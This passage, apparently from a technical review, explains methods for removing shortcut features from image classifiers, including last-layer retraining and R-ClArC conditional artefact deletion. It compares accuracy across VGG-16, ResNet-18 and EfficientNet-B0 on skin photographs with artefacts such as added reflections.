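When Tsoy and Konstantinov trained only the last layer on clean data, with the earlier layers frozen after training on data that nearly always contained the shortcut, 67% to 88% of the extra error disappeared. Most of the core information was therefore still available to the last layer, and the remaining 12% to 33% of the extra error gives a rough idea of how much the frozen layers had lost. They measured whole blocks rather than directions and didn't test a sensitivity penalty, so these figures only suggest how much flattening a late layer could recover.

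### Suppressing only where the artefact is present

If the shortcut direction also contains useful information, a method can preserve that information in images without the shortcut. Bareeva and colleagues do this with R-ClArC (Reactive Class Artifact Compensation). The network first makes an ordinary prediction. R-ClArC then deletes the shortcut direction and reruns the later layers only if a chosen condition is met. The condition can be that the predicted class is linked to the shortcut, that a detector finds the shortcut, or that both are true.

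They tested it on skin photographs with three artefacts: band-aids, skin markings and reflections. The table gives percentage accuracy on original images without an artefact, then on images to which they had added a reflection.

| When the method deletes the direction | VGG-16 | ResNet-18 | EfficientNet-B0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 79.5 / 20.1 | 83.3 / 50.1 | 85.3 / 57.9 |
| Always | 63.8 / 56.8 | 61.0 / 45.1 | 51.5 / 51.7 |
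| Predicted class linked to the artefact | 78.2 / 47.7 | 83.3 / 59.5 | 78.6 / 65.7 |
| Detector finds the artefact | 79.2 / 27.6 | 83.0 / 46.2 | 83.5 / 59.8 |
| Both | 79.2 / 27.4 | 83.0 / 50.3 | 84.4 / 63.0 |

Deleting the direction only when both conditions held kept accuracy on clean images within one point of the original network's. But accuracy on images with a reflection improved by only 0.2 points for ResNet-18, and VGG-16 did much better on them when the method always deleted the direction. The detector sometimes misses the artefact, and the method then leaves the network unchanged. Using the predicted class as the only condition gave higher accuracy on the reflection images in all three networks.

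The FunnyBirds results are weaker than they look. With the green box, ResNet-18 reached 97.6% accuracy on clean images and 97.0% on images with a box when the method used the detector. But deleting the direction made this network predict class 0 for every clean image, and the researchers had added boxes only to class 0 birds. The corrected network could therefore classify the images with a box correctly without recognising the bird. Testing it on class 1 birds with a green box would show whether it recognises them.

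Even with a perfect detector, deletion discards core information in images that contain the artefact. In the example with a cosine of 0.8, accuracy could be 84.1% on images without the artefact but would stay at 72.6% on images with it, so worst-group accuracy would not improve. If the artefact always moved the representation by the same known amount, subtracting that amount would keep the core signal and give 84.1% on both. Real artefacts vary in size and position, so subtraction would work only partly.

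### Suppressing only for the affected class

A feature can be a shortcut for one class and useful for another. The timestamp in the tench experiment is an example, since digits help to identify a digital clock. Dreyer and colleagues preserved accuracy on such related classes by penalising only the tench score. Accuracy on those classes fell when they penalised all the scores, as it did with methods that change the representation for every class.

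Penalising only the tench score stops timestamps from making the model label other objects as tench, but it does not flatten every boundary. The boundary between tench and digital clock depends on the difference between their scores. If the clock score still rises when a timestamp appears, the model can label a timestamped photograph of a tench as a digital clock. The penalty also doesn't help when the overlap lies within one class, as when the score for a skin disease depends on both reflections and pale skin.
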